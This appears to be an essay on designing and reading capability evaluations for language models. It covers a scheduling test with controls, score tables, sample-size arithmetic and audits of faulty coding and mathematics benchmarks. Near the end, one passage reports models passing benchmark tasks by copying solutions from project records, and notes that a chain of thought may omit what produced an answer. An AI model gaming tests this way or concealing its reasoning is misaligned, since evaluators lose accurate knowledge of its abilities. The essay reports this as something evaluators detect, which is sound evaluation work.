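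In larger problems, the evaluator keeps this symmetry by also reversing people's absences, so someone away in the first hour of one version is away in the last hour of the other. The two versions then have the same number of solutions and need the same amount of searching, so they differ mainly in how familiar the rule is. As with sums in an unfamiliar base, a wrong answer can show that the model fell back on the ordinary rule if it puts every briefing first.

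A short problem is one day with six meetings and six hours. A long problem combines eight such days, with no rules linking them, so it adds work without making any single day harder. Errors add up as they do in the long puzzles. If a model solves 95% of the short problems and its errors are independent, it should solve about 66% (0.95⁸) of the long ones. Only a score well below 66% needs another explanation.

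Crossing the two rules with the two lengths gives four sets of problems. If the evaluator gave only the long problems under the unfamiliar rule, she could not tell whether a low score came from the length, the rule or the scheduling.

### Controls for the other demands

Three smaller tests measure what else the problems require.

- **Rule check.** The model answers questions about the unfamiliar rule, such as "The budget meeting is at 10. May its briefing be at 9?" Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always says "yes" scores 50%.
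- **Copying control.** The prompt describes a finished eight-day timetable in ordinary sentences, and the model writes it out in the required format. The answer is as long as a real one but needs no scheduling.
- **Choice test.** The model sees a short problem under the unfamiliar rule and two timetables for it. One is valid, and the other has a single fault, which may be a clash, an absent person or a misplaced briefing.

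The choice test has the lowest demands, but it tests slightly less than the target ability, because checking a timetable is easier than making one. Hu and Frank acknowledge that the options researchers write for such tests may contain unintended clues, and that wrong options designed to be tempting can make choosing harder than producing an answer.

One way to find such clues is to remove the information a solver should need. In *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, Ivanova (2023) recommends checking whether a model prefers the same answer when the question is missing. She describes how Elazar and colleagues did this with sentences about a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it's too large". They removed the first half of each sentence, which left no basis for choosing between the trophy and the suitcase, but language models still picked the expected answer more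 often than chance. The scheduling evaluator can repeat her choice test without the rules or the list of absences. If the model still does much better than 50%, it is picking out the valid timetables by some other feature.

Developmental psychologists have long had to design controls for subjects who can't explain their answers, and Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, recommends using their methods to study large language models. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives an example of how many rounds this can take. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that pushed a struggling climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helpful scenes. When they varied the bouncing, the infants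 preferred whichever puppet appeared in the scenes with bouncing. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. A replication in 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

The 2012 control cast doubt on the first result, but the control itself may have been faulty. An evaluator who adds a copying task should expect the same scrutiny of that task. For example, if the sentences to be copied are harder to read than the scheduling problems, a model's failure to copy them won't show that it has trouble with long answers.

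### Reading the pattern of scores

The table shows invented results for five models and a group of people. The people get the same instructions and worked example as the models, and they can take notes but cannot use a computer program.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary rule | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 6% | 92% |
| Short, unfamiliar rule | 94% | 94% | 4% | 40% | 5% | 86% |
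| Long, ordinary rule | 66% | 10% | 66% | 66% | 0% | 51% |
| Long, unfamiliar rule | 61% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Rule check | 99% | 99% | 6% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Copying control | 99% | 15% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Choice test | 97% | 97% | 64% | 94% | 55% | 93% |

**Model A** makes rare errors that accumulate. Its scores on the short problems predict its scores on the long ones, and it does better than people on both. A paper that reported only its 61% on long problems under the unfamiliar rule could make it look weak.

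Model B schedules well but can't reliably write a long timetable, even when it only has to copy one. Its failures on the long problems are therefore poor evidence about its ability to schedule.

**Model C** has not learned the new rule. Its 6% on yes-or-no questions is too low for guessing, so it must be applying the ordinary rule consistently. That also explains its 64% on the choice test, where it misjudges the timetables with a misplaced briefing but spots the clashes and absences. The evaluator should reword the rule and retest the model before drawing any conclusions about its scheduling ability.

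**Model D** knows the unfamiliar rule and can usually recognise a timetable that follows it, but often fails to make one. Its results are the best evidence in the table for a scheduling method tied to the ordinary rule. The unfamiliar rule can't be much harder in itself, because people scored only six points lower under it. The model still solves 40% of the short problems under that rule, so the evaluator can claim that it is unreliable at them, but not that it can't do them.

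**Model E** fails short problems under both rules, although it understands the unfamiliar rule and can write out a long timetable. It does little better than chance even when it only has to choose an answer. The evaluator has ruled out the main auxiliary demands, so Model E gives the strongest evidence of the five models that the ability is missing. The result does not support her original claim that the model could schedule under the ordinary rule.

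The evaluator should also test several models from one family. Suppose D is the middle-sized of three models that all solve about 95% of the short problems under the ordinary rule. If the smallest solves 12% under the unfamiliar rule and the largest solves 78%, the weakness shrinks as model size increases. If all three solve about 40%, size is not helping, and she has a reason to look at their training instead.

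Results from one reversed rule may not hold for other unfamiliar rules, even with two hundred problems about late briefings. Ivanova advises researchers to check whether a result extends beyond a single test, which here means repeating the scheduling comparison with several other unfamiliar rules.

### How many problems the test needs

A score of zero on a small test leaves a lot of room for success. The Wilson interval is a standard estimate of the range of true success rates that fit a score. When a model solves none of *n* problems, the 95% interval runs from zero to

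*z*² / (*n* + *z*²)

where *z* is 1.96, so *z*² is about 3.84. For ten problems, the upper limit is 3.84 / 13.84, or 28%. For 25 problems, it is 3.84 / 28.84, or 13%. (The slightly lower limits of 26% and 11% in the discussion of long puzzles come from a one-sided calculation.) The evaluator's threshold for "can't" was one success in ten, and the model would have to fail 35 problems in a row to bring the upper limit below that.

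Comparing two conditions takes more problems. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of a given size four times out of five. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% with the usual 5% threshold for significance, each condition needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² = 196

problems, or roughly 200.

Pairing can reduce this number. Each ordinary problem in the scheduling test has a reversed partner, so the evaluator can count the pairs where the model solves one and fails the other. Suppose the model solves only the ordinary version in 12% of pairs and only the reversed version in 2%. The difference is still ten points, but she needs only about 110 pairs to detect it. Pairing helps because some problems are hard under either rule, and comparing partners removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. If success on one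 version were unrelated to success on the other, she would still need about 200 pairs.

To find out whether the unfamiliar rule does more harm on long problems than on short ones, a researcher would need about twice as many problems in each condition, because the result is a difference between two differences, each with its own sampling error. Running 25 problems eight times each would not replace 200 different problems, since repeated failures on the same problem can share a cause.

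Few benchmark papers do such calculations. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

### Making sure that every problem can be solved

Larger samples don't help if the test problems are faulty. The unsolvable river-crossing puzzles in Apple's study were easy to miss, and audits in 2026 found similar faults in tests that experts had already checked.

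SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. Before OpenAI released the set in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

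In one task, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the description didn't give that name, so a programmer could repair the fault correctly and still fail. In another, the tests checked repairs to three faults, but the description covered only one.

OpenAI audited only tasks that its model tended to fail, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so their remaining failures were weak evidence of the limits of their programming ability. Broken tasks stay unsolved as models learn to solve the others, so they make up a growing share of the failures.

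OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% broken, and a review by software engineers found 34.1%. In a separate audit, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* judged between 15% and 24% of the tasks to be unsolvable.

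The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, which is possible because some faults make a test too easy. The engineers judged the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks to be weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass. An audit of only the tasks the model failed would miss many of these. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in the outcome, and the independent audit is useful support.

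Faults in a benchmark can distort every model's score without changing the order of the models. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch's second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20, but in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people had checked the problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, or 42% of the original set in total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. The correction would therefore have invalidated claims about how much mathematics the models couldn't do, but usually not claims that one model was better than another.

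Scheduling problems are easier to check than research mathematics, because a conventional program can try every timetable. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to puzzles such as sudoku. Its software generates a new problem, finds all the solutions, discards the problem if there are none, and accepts any valid answer from the model. It also leaves out problems whose answers would exceed the model's output limit. The scheduling evaluator should do the same, but report which problems she left out, since a customer may need a timetable that long.

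The instructions must also match the scoring. Opus and Lawsen point out that Apple's Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest list of moves, although the scoring accepted any valid list. Finding the shortest list can be much harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instructions might have done extra work for no credit. An evaluator who will accept any valid timetable should state that in the prompt.

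### Wrong answers, partial progress and effort

A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote during a test, including any visible chain of thought and tool use. The evaluator should read a random sample of transcripts and sort the failures by cause. A failed timetable might follow the ordinary rule, contain a clash, stop halfway, or be correct but in a layout the scoring program couldn't read. A second reader should sort the same sample without seeing the first reader's decisions. If 30 of 50 failures follow the ordinary rule, the 95% interval for that share runs from 46% to 72%, which is precise enough to identify a common cause.

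Sorting a model's failures by type can separate abilities that a single score combines. In a study of coloured-grid puzzles described in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, models that received the puzzles as pictures sometimes stated the intended rule but got the size of the grid wrong. In those cases, they had found the pattern but failed because of poor vision.

Successes need the same scrutiny as failures. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, its chain of thought included a detail from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that detail, but the task description didn't mention it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions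 from the projects' records. A chain of thought may leave out what led to an answer, so a model may have copied a solution even if its chain of thought doesn't mention it.

Reading transcripts is slow, so some researchers have another language model do it. Ivanova warns that problems that are hard for the model under test may also be hard for the model marking its work. She recommends marking with a different kind of model and comparing its marks with those given by people.

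Scores for partial progress show how close a failed attempt came. If only perfect eight-day timetables count, a model that gets seven days right scores the same as one that writes nothing. The evaluator should report the share of complete timetables, the share of correct days, and where the first mistake usually falls. For model A, these figures would show that 95% of days were correct, even though a third of its long timetables contained a mistake.

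She should also state how hard she tried to get the model's best performance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* does this well. It prints the whole prompt, lists the software models may use, and gives a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, with a forced answer after 660,000. It also links to records of the public problems, so outsiders can see what the models did.

Without these details, readers can't explain why two scores for one model differ. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 11% on FrontierMath in Epoch's own run, well below other reported figures. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests extra computation, tools, other supporting software or a vote among many answers as possible reasons, but the evaluators did not know which was responsible.

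Companies may also change a chatbot without telling its users. Frank (2023) argued in a Twitter thread that researchers have to treat such systems as "non-human subjects" because they can't fix the version or the random choices. The evaluator should therefore record the date and the exact model name, and repeat a sample of the problems to see how much the answers vary.

### Where good advice conflicts

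Ivanova recommends testing people and models under the same conditions by default. If people do well without practice, she argues, a model with human-level performance should manage without worked examples too. But an evaluator who wants to claim that a model lacks an ability has to look for the prompt that helps the model most. The scheduling test therefore needs two runs: one under matched conditions to support the comparison with people, and one with the best prompts and settings the evaluator can find to support any claim about what the model can't do.

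Searching for good prompts can also inflate a score. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 problems, and each prompt has a true success rate of 50%, the best one may score about 63% by luck. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of problems and testing it on another.

Ivanova wants researchers to put all their materials and code online so that others can repeat the study, but Bean and colleagues recommend holding some problems back because published ones may enter the training data of later models. If a program generates the problems, the evaluator can publish the program and some examples while keeping the test problems private. Keeping problems private makes errors harder for outsiders to find, however. Epoch has published only twelve FrontierMath problems, so most readers could not find the faults in the rest.

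Outsiders can use closed models but can't inspect them. Ivanova sees a case for no longer running psychological tests on these models, because researchers can't check the training data and may lose access to the version they tested. But she also accepts that people need to know what widely used products can do. Open models are therefore better for studying how an ability works, though closed models still have to be tested to find out whether current products are reliable or safe.

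Researchers also have to choose between a few carefully written problems and many that are easier to produce. Ivanova compares WinoGrande with the Winograd Schema Challenge, the older test that inspired it. The older test had fewer than 300 problems, all written by scholars and now freely available online. WinoGrande is far larger, but some of its problems contain typing errors or doubtful assumptions, such as that a person who is good at maths is likely to be a professor. A generator with a solver can produce thousands of correct scheduling problems, but they will be more alike and more artificial than real office calendars. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-life tasks.

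Paying people is likely to be the largest expense in the scheduling test. With 200 problems in each of the four main conditions and 100 in each of the three controls, a model must give 1,100 answers. Testing three sizes of model under both matched and best conditions produces 6,600 answers, which a computer can collect without supervision. If a person needs four minutes for one day's timetable, the 400 short problems take about 27 hours and the 400 long ones about 213 hours. At £15 an hour, this costs about £3,600, excluding the controls.

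The evaluator could save most of this time by giving people only 50 long problems under each rule, which would take 53 hours but leave wider intervals. A smaller team might drop the long problems and make no claim about length. Dropping the rule check or the solver would be a mistake, because both take little effort and a fault in the instructions or the problems could invalidate everything else. A paper that makes a modest claim doesn't need every safeguard.

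Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed included a human baseline, so the cost may be discouraging researchers. Their review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so current practice may differ.

### Questions for a paper that reports a failure

A reader can check most of this without rerunning the test:

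1. What exactly does the paper claim that the model can't do, and what result would have refuted the claim?
2. Does every problem have a solution, and would the scoring accept all correct answers?
3. What did the test require besides the target ability, and did the researchers measure those demands separately?
4. How did the same model do on a shorter, more familiar or less demanding version?
5. How did people do on the same problems, and did they have the same instructions, practice and tools?
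6. Which models did the researchers test, when did they test them, and did larger or newer ones do better?
7. How many different problems were there, and what range of success rates fits the score?
8. How much did the researchers do to get the model's best performance?
9. What do the wrong answers have in common?
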